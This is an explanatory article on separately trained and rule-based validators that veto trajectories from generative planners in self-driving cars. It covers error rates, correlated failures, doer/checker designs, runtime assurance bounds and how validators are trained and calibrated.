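# Separately trained validators that approve or reject the trajectories a generative planner proposes

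## What a plan validator does and how it can be wrong

In an autonomous machine, a planner proposes what to do next, and a plan validator approves or rejects each proposal before the machine carries it out. Engineers add a validator when they cannot show in advance that every proposal will be safe, which is usually the case with a generative planner. A generative planner samples plans from a distribution learned from data, such as recordings of human driving. Most of the samples resemble good driving, but the sampling itself does not rule out a smooth, plausible plan that would hit a pedestrian.

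A self-driving car's plan is a trajectory, a path with timing that specifies the car's positions and speeds over the next few seconds. Drones and household robots follow other kinds of plans, but the car is the best first example because its planning cycle is short and several developers have publicly described theirs.

The field has no settled name for the validator. Engineers of dependable systems write "checker" or "monitor", and language-model researchers prefer "verifier". "Approval network" would suit a validator that is a neural network, but it is not a standard term. "Critic" is the word most likely to mislead. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the robotaxi company Waymo describes its own software and uses "Critic" for a system that finds bad behaviour in driving logs after the drive. The check on board the car is a separate "validation layer".

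### One planning cycle

Suppose a delivery van has stopped in the lane ahead and a cyclist is coming from behind on the left. The car has to wait or pull out.

The cycle starts with the sensors. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), cameras are used to read signs and the colour of traffic lights, lidar uses lasers to measure the three-dimensional shape of the surroundings, and radar tracks speed and works in rain, fog and dust. Perception software turns these signals into a scene description, which records nearby objects, their speeds and probable next moves, the lanes and the state of the traffic lights. In the example, the description should contain one stationary van and one moving cyclist.

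The planner proposes one or more trajectories from the scene description. The open-source driving system Autoware offers a planner that uses a diffusion model, a network that starts from random numbers and removes noise in steps until a trajectory remains. It produces ten plans a second by default. In this example, the planner proposes pulling out around the van.

The validator runs next. Autoware's *Detailed architectural interface* describes a "safety gate" at this point that removes every candidate that exceeds the vehicle's limits, crosses a map boundary that the car must not cross, or fails a check on traffic lights or crosswalks. Every 100 milliseconds, according to Autoware's *Trajectory Selector*, the software discards stale candidates, merges the remaining ones from the generative planner and a backup planner, and validates each. Autoware 2.0.0 contains this code but does not launch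 it yet. Autoware's checks are hand-written rules, but a trained validator would run at the same point in the cycle. In the example of the van and the cyclist, a validator that tests for collisions would compare the proposed trajectory with the cyclist's predicted path, find that they meet in two seconds, and reject the plan.

An approved trajectory goes to the controller, which converts it into steering and braking. After a rejection, the car must take another candidate, switch to the backup planner (in Autoware, a simple program that follows the centre of the lane), or brake to a stop. *Planning Validator*, the documentation of another Autoware checking component, lists three settings for an invalid trajectory: pass it on anyway, pass on nothing, or repeat the last valid trajectory. Under the first setting, the component can warn about a trajectory but cannot stop the car from driving it.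 Repeating the last valid trajectory is harmless for a tenth of a second but gets worse with every further cycle, because the scene has changed since that trajectory was planned.

A validator with a full veto can stop a plan regardless of the planner's confidence. If high confidence could override the validator, the same fault that produced a bad plan could also raise the planner's confidence enough to override the rejection.

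### Producing a plan and judging one

The planner and the validator compute different things. Ng and Jordan give the standard definitions in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*. A generative model learns the joint probability p(x, y) of inputs x and labels y, while a discriminative model learns only p(y | x), the probability of a label given the input. In driving, the planner learns p(τ | o), a distribution over trajectories τ given the observed scene o, and draws samples from it. A discriminative validator takes the scene and a trajectory and estimates p(unsafe | o, τ), the probability that the trajectory is unsafe, but does not propose trajectories itself.

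The planner's own probability cannot replace that number, because it measures how typical a trajectory is of the training data. Even a highly typical manoeuvre can kill someone if the scene contains one unusual object.

Ng and Jordan also compared the two approaches on classification tasks, using logistic regression as the discriminative method and naive Bayes as the generative one. Their analysis gives logistic regression the lower error when data are plentiful. But naive Bayes can reach its own lowest error, which is somewhat higher, with far fewer examples. The number it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of parameters, while the number logistic regression needs grows in proportion to the parameters. These are simple classifiers, so the results don't show how a large network will judge trajectories. How many examples a method needs is still relevant, because a trained validator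 has to learn from unsafe plans, which are scarce.

The usual argument that judging is easier than producing is that a generator has to find a good output in a vast space, whereas an evaluator only has to check the one it receives (*Rubric Curriculum RL*, 2026). Anyone with a perfect evaluator could generate good outputs by proposing them at random and testing each one, so the extra work in generating is the search.

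*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) works out when judging an output is easier than producing a correct one. If S is the set of all possible outputs and A is the set of correct ones, random proposals with a perfect check need |S| / |A| attempts on average. Judging is therefore far easier than producing when only one of astronomically many outputs is correct. This advantage shrinks as A grows, and it can reverse. The paper compares this to darts, where a bigger board is easier to hit but its exact edge can stay hard to trace.

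On an ordinary stretch of road, thousands of slightly different trajectories are acceptable, and the planner has to find only one. The validator has to decide where acceptable driving ends, for example whether a car may pass a cyclist at 40 kilometres an hour with 60 centimetres to spare. So the search argument alone does not show that a driving validator will outperform its planner. The case for a validator is stronger where the boundary between right and wrong answers is clear, because the number of right answers then doesn't matter. Chandak and colleagues give the example of odd numbers, which are plentiful and trivial to check. Checking whether two predicted paths overlap in space and time is also a short calculation, however much computing it took to predict them.

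The measurements comparing generation with verification come from language models, and they are mixed. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics, had three models grade the individual steps of their own solutions and compared their grades with those of human annotators. The share of steps they graded correctly was consistently higher than the share they had got right. This is a low bar, because a model that approved every step would match the second share exactly. Chandak and colleagues found that models' abilities to generate and judge answers were close on two popular benchmarks, with the smaller models worse at judging, though they counted a judgement as correct only if the model accepted the right option and rejected all the wrong ones. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites work in which generation outperformed verification.

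A validator can also be right for the wrong reason. Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model to pick the correct answer from the options alone, without seeing the question. It was right 83% of the time on a benchmark with two options per question, and 41% of the time on one where guessing would give 10%, because the wrong options differed from the right ones in ways that didn't depend on the question. Similarly, if the unsafe trajectories in a validator's training data happen to be jerkier than the safe ones, the validator can do well in testing by detecting jerkiness, and then approve a smooth trajectory that hits a wall.

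### A veto on one plan, a ranking of many

Choosing the best of several plans is a different task from judging one. A perfect validator could choose by testing each candidate and returning one that passes. Chandak and colleagues point out that a system that can choose the right plan can't necessarily validate one, because choosing presupposes that one of the options is right.

Many driving systems rank candidate trajectories. In *RAD-2* (2026), a diffusion model generates a set of candidates and a second network, the discriminator, reorders them. *AI Alignment*, from the self-driving company Aurora, describes the company's "Proposer-Ranker" architecture, in which one part proposes a broad set of behaviours and the other ranks them. Ranking alone always selects a trajectory, even if every candidate would hit a cyclist. A validator can reject the entire set, and then the fallback takes over.

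Autoware's design first rejects unsafe plans and then ranks the rest. Its diffusion planner makes a single candidate by default, so the ranking can only compare it with the backup planner's output, and the choice of plan depends mostly on the safety check. A scorer, a model that gives each candidate a number, can also serve as a validator if its designer sets a minimum score for approval.

### Four outcomes, and a worked example

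A validator approves or rejects each plan the planner proposes. It can be wrong by approving an unsafe plan (a false approval) or by rejecting a safe one (a false rejection).

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, studied monitors for perception software, but their account of the effects of errors also applies to plan validators. In the simplest treatment, missed detections reduce safety and needless alarms reduce availability, the machine's ability to do its job. They add that needless alarms can reduce safety too. A car that brakes hard on a motorway for no reason risks being hit from behind.

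In a hypothetical example, a validator checks 1,000,000 plans, of which 100 are unsafe. It misses 5% of the unsafe plans and blocks 0.1% of the safe ones.

| | Validator approves | Validator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 100 unsafe plans | 5 (false approvals) | 95 (right) |
| 999,900 safe plans | about 998,900 (right) | about 1,000 (false rejections) |

The validator catches 19 of every 20 unsafe plans, but only 95 of its roughly 1,095 vetoes, or about 9%, are correct. Safe plans outnumber unsafe ones by about ten thousand to one, so even a very small error rate on safe plans produces more false vetoes than there are unsafe plans. For at least half of its vetoes to be correct, the validator would have to block no more than about one safe plan in 10,500, roughly a tenth of its current rate.

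Overall accuracy is not a useful measure of this validator. It judges 99.90% of plans correctly, but a program that approved every plan would judge 99.99% correctly.

At ten plans a second, a million plans take about 28 hours of driving. That averages one false rejection every 100 seconds and one false approval every five and a half hours. The errors will cluster, because successive plans are not independent. The cyclist beside the van stays there for several seconds, and in three seconds the planner produces thirty nearly identical plans. The 100 unsafe plans could therefore come from three or four dangerous moments.

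A validator's misses tend to cluster, because whatever caused the first one, perhaps an odd viewing angle, is usually still present a tenth of a second later. The five false approvals may well be half a second of a single failure. If misses were independent, each with a probability of 5%, a validator that missed a danger once would have a 95% chance of catching it at the next check, and the chance of ten misses in a row would be about one in ten trillion. False rejections cluster too. A thousand scattered ones might make the ride jerky, while the same thousand in blocks of thirty would mean about 33 occasions on which the car refuses a good plan for three seconds.

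### What planner and validator can share

The 5% miss rate in the example is an average over unsafe plans in general. On the road, the relevant miss rate is the one for unsafe plans that this particular planner proposes. It can be much higher if whatever misled the planner also misleads the validator. Guerin and colleagues warn that their measures of a monitor hold only for the monitored model and the test conditions. Planner and validator have correlated failures when they go wrong on the same inputs more often than expected by chance. Some of these failures occur because certain scenes are hard for any system, and the rest come from what the planner and validator have in common.

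The planner and validator may share sensors. If low sun blinds the only camera that covers the left side of the car, every program that depends on that camera misses a cyclist there.

More often, the planner and validator share the scene description. Autoware's *Trajectory safety filter* lists the inputs to one such validator: the candidate trajectories, the map, the car's own position and the predicted objects from perception. Its collision test can work correctly on those inputs and still approve a fatal plan if perception left a cyclist off the list of objects. A less obvious shared component is the World Decoder, a part of Waymo's large driving model that, according to Waymo, generates both the trajectories and signals for validating them.

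Shared training data and labels can also make the planner and validator fail in the same cases, even if they share no onboard parts. If both networks learned from the same recordings, a vehicle that never appears in those recordings is new to both. If the annotators marked close passes of cyclists as normal driving, the planner learns to produce them and the validator learns to approve them.

A shared specification, the written account of what counts as unsafe, is harder to notice. If nobody on the team thought of flooded roads, two groups of programmers can work from the specification separately and neither program will check for standing water.

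Finally, networks from the same model family may share blind spots, whether they have the same architecture or start from the same large pretrained model. Waymo says it has a Critic because the driving software would otherwise be "grading its own homework", but it derives both from the same foundation model.

CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), written by the robotaxi company Zoox, describes an extra layer of collision checking that examines the planned trajectory with "its own perception and algorithms"; The Next Web (2026) calls this a power of veto. With separate perception, the checker may still detect a cyclist who is missing from the main scene description. However, the two perception systems may still share sensors, training data or labels, and Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) cautions that the framework reflects the company's own methodology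 and assumptions and has no independent certification. Separate perception also adds a source of false rejections, because the checker can detect a cyclist who is not there.

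## Hand-written checks on a learned driving planner

An extra collision checker that can veto trajectories is one version of what safety engineers call a doer/checker design. A complex component, the doer, does the work, and a simpler component, the checker, can stop it. Engineers build only the checker to the highest safety standard. Such standards call for tracing every requirement through the design to a test, which is hard for a neural network because its developers know how it behaves only on the inputs they have tried. In a car, the planner is the doer and the validator is the checker, so the planner may occasionally be wrong as long as the validator catches the error.

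Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that the checker is usually less permissive than the doer. Engineers let it treat some safe situations as unsafe so that its calculations stay simple enough to verify. For example, a checker that keeps a wide margin around every obstacle might refuse an alley only slightly wider than the car. Reducing these false rejections requires a more complex checker, which means more of the system has to meet the high standard.

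Koopman, too, warns against letting a confident doer overrule the checker. A less obvious bypass arises in designs where the checker steps in only if the doer reports a fault or stops sending a regular "alive" signal, because a timer can keep sending that signal after most of the driving software has crashed. Another arises when the checker covers only some hazards, since the car's safety then depends on the doer for the rest. Koopman suggests imagining that the doer is malicious and knows the full design. If it could still cause a crash, the doer is safety-critical, and engineers must build it to a high standard as well.

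### SafetyNet in San Francisco

In *SafetyNet* (2021), Vitelli, Chang and colleagues at Toyota's subsidiary Woven Planet ran public-road tests of a learned planner with hand-written checks. The planner was a neural network trained on 300 hours of human driving to reproduce the driver's path. It produced a single trajectory instead of sampling several, so it was not generative, but the checks would work the same way on a sampled trajectory.

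A rule-based "fallback layer" tested each trajectory before the car drove it:

- **Physical limits.** The layer compared acceleration, curvature, steering and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) at every point with limits from tests of the real vehicle, which the team usually tightened for comfort.
- **Traffic rules.** It rejected any trajectory that ran a stop sign or a red light, violated another road user's right of way or left the drivable surface.
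- **Collisions.** It drew the predicted positions of other road users on a grid and tested for overlap with the car's planned positions. It also rejected trajectories that left too little distance or time to the vehicle ahead.

The layer rejected any plan that failed a single test. After a rejection, it generated a set of simple trajectories along the lane, in which the car held its speed, kept its distance or made an emergency stop, and ran the same tests on them. The car drove whichever passing trajectory τᵢ was closest to the planner's trajectory τ̄, as measured by ‖τ̄ − τᵢ‖₂. When the planner cut a corner too tightly, a trajectory that followed the lane round the corner was usually closer to the plan than an emergency stop, so the car did not have to halt.

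Vitelli's team ran closed-loop simulations on 80 hours of recorded driving excluded from the training data. The simulated road users could speed up or brake in response to the car but otherwise followed their recorded paths.

| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Planner alone | Planner with fallback layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
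| Passiveness | 213.9 | 277.0 |

A "collision" here includes coming within 5 centimetres of a road user, an obstacle or the edge of the road. The layer prevented 95% of these events, but one still occurred about every 217 miles, far too often for a car without a safety driver. "Passiveness" means that the car had fallen behind the recorded human driver and was travelling more than 5 metres per second slower. It rose by 29.5%, which Vitelli and colleagues accept as a trade-off for fewer collisions. The simulation reconstructed each scene from recorded perception output, so any object that perception had missed was also missing from the test.

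With the layer switched on, collisions stayed close to zero even for planners trained on less than 50 hours of driving, which drove erratically without it. The team concluded that developers could safely deploy immature planners. A simulation with perfect information about its scenes isn't enough to support that conclusion, but the result does show the design's appeal, because most of the safety came from the checks rather than the planner's training.

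Some of the planner's errors were easy to catch with a simple check. The network tended to plan as if all vehicles were of similar size, so some of its paths clipped buses. The overlap test caught these errors because it used the bus's real dimensions from the scene description.

The layer missed other errors. In one simulated scene, it approved a trajectory that took the car close to the line separating it from oncoming traffic. An oncoming vehicle then changed speed abruptly, and the fallback trajectory could no longer keep a comfortable distance from it. The layer set no limit on how close the car could come to a lane boundary, and it did not fully allow for errors in the predictions.

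The car drove more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with safety drivers on board. The fallback layer was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time, and Vitelli and colleagues took this to confirm that the planner drove safely more than 90% of the time. The figure does not confirm this, because some of the 7.9% may have been good plans that the layer rejected, and the layer's approval does not prove that the other plans were safe. At the collision rate measured in simulation, 150 miles without a crash would not be surprising.

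### Leaving room for the fallback

In the scene with the oncoming vehicle, the approved plan had used up the space that the fallback would have needed. A validator can test directly whether a plan leaves that space. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes such a test in a planner from the self-driving company Motional. The planner usually generates between 50 and 150 candidate trajectories, removes the unsafe ones with hand-written rules, and uses a learned scorer to choose among the rest.

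The filter keeps the first second of each candidate and replaces the rest with firm braking at 2.5 metres per second squared. It assumes the vehicle ahead brakes harder, at 3.5, and rejects the candidate if the gap ever falls below 1.5 metres. A candidate that would hit something five seconds from now can pass if the car can still stop after driving the first second, because the car will have planned again many times before the collision. Phan-Minh and colleagues consider this less conservative than SafetyNet's check of the whole trajectory.

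In 3,000 simulated scenarios, the filter reduced the collision rate from 0.003 to 0.001 and the tailgating rate from 0.017 to 0.006, while the progress score fell slightly, from 0.986 to 0.971. If the collision rate is the share of scenarios with a collision, about nine scenarios had one without the filter and three with it. The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and could not react to the car. On the Las Vegas Strip, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles without the filter and 6.9 of 8.5 miles with it. The safety driver took over because of undesired behaviour twice without the filter and never with it, but the distances are too short for this comparison to mean much.

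The filter's guarantee holds only when its assumptions do. A vehicle that runs into a stationary lorry stops much faster than 3.5 metres per second squared. The test also measures only the gap to the vehicle ahead, so it would not have helped with the oncoming vehicle in SafetyNet's failure.

### Autoware's selector, step by step

SafetyNet's layer served a single planner, but newer designs put the checks in a separate component so that developers can add or exchange planners. *Mosaic* (2026) combines a rule-based and a learned planner, each with its own emergency brake that worked only below 5 metres per second. The framework disables both brakes and applies one collision test to every candidate trajectory at any speed. If a candidate fails, the software moves on to the next best, and engineers can trace every rejection to a planner and a reason.

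Autoware's selector extends this arrangement to any number of planners. In the van and cyclist example, the generative planner proposes pulling out, and the backup planner proposes a second trajectory.

The selector first merges the candidate trajectories from the two planners. According to Autoware's *Trajectory Concatenator*, it keeps only the latest set from each. If the car's position, its acceleration, the predicted objects or the map is missing, the selector publishes nothing in that cycle. The cycle can continue without traffic-light data.

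Next, the validator removes every candidate that fails an enforced check. The built-in checks that Autoware lists for the current version cover the vehicle's limits, map boundaries that the car must not cross, traffic lights and crosswalks. A description of the trajectory safety filter lists somewhat different checks, with default thresholds: the car may not exceed 16.7 metres per second (60 kilometres an hour), must stay within the mapped lanes for the next three seconds, and must remain at least two seconds away from a collision with any predicted object. Only the collision test, which is missing from the first list, would reject the plan in the cyclist example, because pulling out exceeds no vehicle limit, crosses no forbidden boundary and involves no traffic light or crosswalk. The developer also has to switch the tests on, because Autoware leaves the filter's list of active checks empty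 by default.

The ranker then scores the remaining candidates by their risk level, the planner they came from and optional measures of quality. According to Autoware's description, these measures include distance travelled, sideways acceleration, jerk, time to collision, deviation from the preferred lane and consistency of steering. By default, the ranker samples each trajectory at 16 points half a second apart, gives the near future more weight than the distant future, and adds the results into a single score. Time to collision is only one term in that sum, so greater distance travelled can offset a short time to collision in a dangerous plan that no check has vetoed.

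Finally, the software sends the highest-scoring trajectory to the controller. If no candidate is left, it publishes an empty list, according to Autoware's *Trajectory Adapter*. An empty list does not apply the brakes, so another component has to stop the car when the backup planner's trajectory also fails the checks.

According to Autoware's *Architecture 2.0*, until a release launches the selector, the software passes the diffusion planner's first candidate through a component that can modify it and then to the older planning validator. That validator tests how old the trajectory is, whether it leads to a collision at an intersection or with a vehicle behind, and whether its shape is possible. The shape tests in Autoware's *Trajectory Checker* look for invalid numbers, large gaps between points, excessively sharp turns and excessive sideways acceleration. By default, however, Autoware's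 planning validator passes on even an invalid trajectory, so it cannot block one unless someone changes the setting.

### Safety that does not depend on the planner

A common interface makes it easy to plug in a new planner, but the old safety argument may not still hold with it. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) work out when the argument holds in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a theoretical draft without experiments.

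In their model, the validator computes a set of approved actions from what it has observed. If the planner's proposal is in the set, the machine carries it out; otherwise, the fallback takes over. An action is viable if it meets the safety requirements and leaves the fallback able to work afterwards. SafetyNet's approved plan did not meet the second condition in the scene with the oncoming vehicle.

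The machine carries out only actions from the approved set, so if every action in that set is viable, the planner cannot cause harm through its proposals, however bad it is. If the set contains a nonviable action, some possible planner will propose it. The highest probability of carrying out a nonviable proposal, across all possible planners, therefore equals the probability that the set contains a nonviable action.

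Over a drive of T decisions, this gives

P(violation) ≤ ᾱ₁ + ᾱ₂ + … + ᾱ_T + η

where ᾱₜ is an upper bound on the probability that the approved set at step t contains a nonviable action, and η is the remaining risk in the proof that the fallback works. No property of the planner appears in the formula. A developer can retrain it, replace it or even swap it in the middle of a drive without a new proof. A poor planner costs more rejections and more time in the fallback.

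The bound is demanding because the risks of individual decisions add up. At ten decisions a second, an hour of driving contains 36,000 decisions. To keep the total risk below one in a million, the risk per decision would have to be less than three in a hundred billion, which no road test can measure.

Wan and colleagues avoid the sum by using a validator that starts from a region of possible situations that should contain the true one throughout the drive, and approves only actions that are viable everywhere in that region. If the approval step is deterministic, the bound shrinks to Γ + η, where Γ is the probability that the true situation ever falls outside the region. This suits hand-written rules because, if a rule is programmed correctly, all the statistical risk comes from the estimate of the scene. A short program is also more likely to be correct (dependability researchers speak of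 a "possibly perfect" checker).

### What breaks the guarantee

The guarantee requires that the planner can control the steering and brakes only through the validator, that the set of approved plans is sound as a whole, and that the fallback is separately proven safe. Many validators fail the second condition because they test proposals one by one. Suppose a validator has a 5% chance of approving each unsafe plan, its errors are independent, and a planner in a difficult scene produces only unsafe plans. If the planner tries again after each rejection, the probability that the validator approves at least one plan within k attempts is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 40% for ten attempts and 92% for fifty.

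Sampling until a plan passes is a normal way to use a generative planner, and it can raise the chance that the validator approves an unsafe plan even when the planner isn't malicious. In a car, the increase would probably be smaller than if the validator's errors were independent, because it checks all the candidates against the same scene description and its errors will overlap. If the errors were completely dependent, there would be no increase. But a developer who has measured a 5% miss rate on single plans cannot assume that the rate still holds when the planner submits fifty.

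A waiver for confident planners destroys the guarantee altogether, because a planner that always reports maximum confidence could then skip every check.

Ambiguous observations impose a limit that no validator can escape. Suppose low sun blinds the camera on the left of the car, so that the sensor data are the same whether or not the cyclist is there. Let ᾱ be the probability that the validator approves pulling out when the cyclist is there, and β the probability that it refuses when the lane is clear. Let δ measure how well the sensor data distinguish the two situations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Wan and colleagues prove that

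ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1

If δ is 0, a validator that approves the dangerous manoeuvre at most 1% of the time must refuse the harmless one at least 99% of the time. If δ is 0.5, it must still refuse the harmless one at least 49% of the time. No validator using the same data can do better. Engineers can raise δ by adding a sensor, or have the car do something safe in both situations, such as waiting behind the van.

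A wrong scene description is more dangerous than an ambiguous one. A blinded camera can make the software uncertain, and the validator can then reject the trajectory. But if perception wrongly detects an empty lane with high confidence, the region of possible situations excludes the true one, and the validator approves pulling out. The bound includes this event in Γ, but to estimate Γ, the developer has to know how often perception is confidently wrong, and perception in a self-driving car relies on learned networks. With the proof, the safety argument no longer depends on the planner, but it still depends on perception. Waymo also uses structured data about objects and the road for its onboard validation.

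### Beyond fixed rules

Even when the scene description is correct, somebody has to write down what counts as unsafe. Vitelli and colleagues argue that this is the easy part, because a ban on hitting obstacles takes far less engineering than a formula that balances comfort, safety and progress as a human driver would. They are right about outright collisions, but a wide range of behaviour short of a collision is dangerous without breaking any simple rule.

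SafetyNet's collision test, as described, would approve a plan to pass a cyclist at 40 kilometres an hour with 60 centimetres to spare, because it checks only for overlapping positions and for gaps along the road. An engineer could add a minimum sideways gap of 1.5 metres, but then the car could not drive past parked cars in a narrow street or a cyclist standing at the kerb. The rule would need exceptions for speed, parked vehicles and stopped cyclists, and perhaps a stricter version for a wobbling child. Each addition reduces one kind of error but makes the program harder to verify, and eventually the checker loses the simplicity that justified the design.

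Other hazards are missing from the scene description. If it contains only objects, lanes and traffic lights, no rule can refer to a police officer's gesture to stop. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) describes a related problem with planners built on vision-language models, which process images and text together. It finds the meaning of these planners' decisions hard to verify because the safety rules exist as vague sentences and a deterministic check needs exact logic.

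A learned validator could be trained on examples instead, such as thousands of overtaking manoeuvres that people have labelled acceptable or dangerous. It might then consider speed, distance and the cyclist's behaviour together, without a separate rule for each combination. But the developers would have to accept statistical errors in the validator itself, and the review warns that a validator that interprets language can misread a situation or hallucinate.

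Designers can add a trained validator without giving up the fixed rules. Wan and colleagues note that further restrictions on a certified set can only make it smaller. If the validator only checks plans that the rules have already approved, its mistakes can cause unnecessary fallbacks but cannot let through a plan that the rules rejected.

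## Training a network to judge whether a plan is safe

To train a validator, developers collect plans, label each one safe or unsafe, and adjust a network until its output matches the labels. They then convert the output into a probability of harm and set a threshold above which the validator rejects a plan. The network can be ordinary. The harder tasks are finding enough unsafe plans to train on and estimating small probabilities accurately.

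### Collecting and labelling plans

Recordings of human driving contain few unsafe plans, and simulations may not contain many either. Ferzana (2026), in *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, simulated 2,000 journeys of a wheeled robot among obstacles, many of them with noisy sensors, sensor dropouts or a drifting controller. The robot never hit anything in about a million time steps, so the failure predictor had to learn from near-misses and detours. Ferzana later added 600 journeys, 108 of which ended in contact.

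Developers can also produce unsafe plans by hiding something from the planner. *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues, 2024) deletes a road user from a recorded scene, runs a planner on what remains, then restores the road user and checks whether the plan is still safe. The resulting unsafe plans resemble the planner's normal output, so a validator cannot identify them by their clumsiness.

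Labels can come from simulation, rules or people. A simulator runs the plan and records whether the car hits anything, but the result depends on how the simulated road users behave. If simulated cyclists always brake in time, a plan that pulls out in front of one will be labelled safe. Rules need less computation because they check the plan directly against the recorded or predicted movements of other road users. People can recognise that a car passed much too close even if it didn't hit anything, but they are slow and don't always agree.

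A network trained on labels from a rule also learns the rule's mistakes. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) describes a collision in the accident dataset DeepAccident that a test for overlapping outlines missed, although the dataset records contact after four seconds. A validator trained on that test's labels would have learned that this trajectory was safe.

The developer also has to decide where "unsafe" begins. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, trained a monitor for a network that reads speed signs. They added 25 combinations of haze and blur to 4,110 images and measured the network's accuracy under each combination. They then gave all images with the same combination one label: normal driving if accuracy was above 70%, reduced speed if it was between 40% and 70%, and stop if it was below 40%. The monitor predicted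 the right label for 92% of test images.

Moving either boundary to miss fewer dangers would cause more false warnings, and Vardal and colleagues warn that people may switch off a monitor that warns too often. They also labelled images by the conditions, so a sign that the network read correctly through thick haze still counts as "stop". The 92% therefore measures how well the monitor recognises haze and blur, not misread signs.

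### From a plan to a probability

The network takes the scene and the plan as numbers. For a robot arm, this encoding can be simple. The collision classifier in *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026) takes 11 numbers that describe the arm's configuration and an obstacle, passes them through four layers of 2,048 units, and outputs a single number ℓ, called the logit. The sigmoid function turns the logit into a probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−ℓ)).

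The number of road users varies from scene to scene, so the network first converts each road user, the map and the points of the plan into vectors. An attention mechanism then computes how much each element matters to the plan. In the example of the van and the cyclist, the cyclist should have a large effect on the result and a car parked across the street almost none.

During training, the network minimises the binary cross-entropy

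L = −(1/N) Σᵢ [ w yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

where N is the number of plans, yᵢ is 1 for an unsafe plan and 0 for a safe one, and pᵢ is the network's probability that plan i is unsafe. The weight w is 1 in the basic version. An unsafe plan then adds 0.69 to the sum if the network gives it a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if the network gives it 1%.

If only one plan in 10,000 is unsafe, the safe plans dominate this sum. Giving each unsafe plan a weight of 9,999 would give both groups equal influence. Ferzana also weights failures by severity, giving each example the weight 1 + λc, where c is 1 for a detour, 5 for a near-miss and 25 for a collision. With λ = 2, a collision counts 51 times as much as an uneventful moment.

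Weighting changes what the output means. If the true probability of harm is p, a perfectly trained network with weight w outputs a different number q, where

q / (1 − q) = w · p / (1 − p)

With a weight of 1,000, the network outputs about 50% for a plan with a 0.1% chance of harm. Anyone who wants the probability of harm has to correct the output for this weight.

The formula also suggests that weighting has much the same effect as lowering the threshold for a veto, and Ferzana's results fit this. With a simple classifier, weighting raised the share of near-misses caught from 85.1% to 98.5%, but also raised the share of harmless moments flagged from 14.3% to 33.3%. When Ferzana compared methods at the same rate of false alarms, the advantage shrank to 98.6% against 98.4%. In the journeys that included collisions, weights that also increased near obstacles and when sensing was poor raised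 the share of collisions caught to 98.4%, but the classifier then flagged 79.9% of harmless moments.

### Setting the threshold

Let A be the cost of a false approval and R the cost of a false rejection. If a plan has a probability p of causing harm, approving it costs pA on average and rejecting it costs (1 − p)R. Rejecting is cheaper when

pA > (1 − p)R, which means p > R / (A + R)

If a false approval is 1,000 times as bad as a false rejection, the validator should reject any plan with more than a 1 in 1,001 chance of harm, or about 0.1%.

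This holds only if the fallback is harmless. If the fallback causes harm with probability f, rejecting adds an expected loss of fA, and the threshold rises to (R + fA) / (A + R). With a fallback that causes harm once in 1,000 uses, the threshold doubles to about 0.2%.

With a threshold this low, the validator has to distinguish a plan with a 0.05% chance of harm from one with a 1% chance. If it approves the riskier plan, the expected loss is 10R, ten times the loss from a needless rejection.

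A network is calibrated if its probabilities match how often harm occurs. For example, of all the plans it gives a 1% chance of harm, 1% should turn out harmful. Neural networks often need a correction after training. A common one is to divide every logit by a constant called the temperature, which developers fit on plans they kept out of training. This doesn't change how the plans rank by risk, but it can change the probabilities a lot. For example, dividing by 3 turns a probability of 0.1% into 9%.

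Good calibration at high probabilities does not guarantee it at low ones. Li, Que and colleagues (2026), in *CoSel*, train a network to predict where other road users may go, and calculate the risk of a trajectory from those predictions. The probability that a trajectory is safe is the product, over all road users i, of

(1 − eᵢ) + eᵢ sᵢ

where eᵢ is the probability that the road user exists and sᵢ the probability that its predicted movements avoid the car. If there are two road users with collision risks of 10% and 20%, the trajectory is safe with a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%.

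In simulated towns that the network had not seen in training, test trajectories with a predicted risk of 35% led to a collision 24% of the time, so the estimate was too cautious. But when the network had only the car's own detections, 7.1% of the trajectories with a predicted risk of zero hit another road user, about 70 times the 0.1% threshold. One likely reason is that an undetected road user contributes nothing to the product, so the predicted risk can be exactly zero on a street full of hidden pedestrians.

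CoSel rejects a trajectory only if its predicted risk is above 30%. Taken literally, this threshold implies that a false approval is just 2.3 times as bad as a false rejection. Li and colleagues instead justify it on the grounds that predictions several seconds ahead are vague, so a strict threshold would reject most moving trajectories near an intersection, and that the car will check again at the next step. This is reasonable, but it means the predicted risk is not the probability that approving the trajectory now will cause harm. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) likewise tests braking thresholds between 1% and 50%, all far above 0.1%.

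Checking calibration at 0.1% takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 plans in the lowest-risk group are harmful, a developer needs to test about 3,000 independent plans from that group, even if none turns out to be harmful. Successive plans from one drive are not independent.

### Thresholds from successful runs

Some developers avoid probabilities and set the threshold from runs in which nothing went wrong. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) takes the highest danger score from each of 19 successful runs and uses the largest as the threshold. If a new run under the same conditions is also successful, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20 scores, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the threshold and causing a false alarm. This method is a form of conformal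 prediction.

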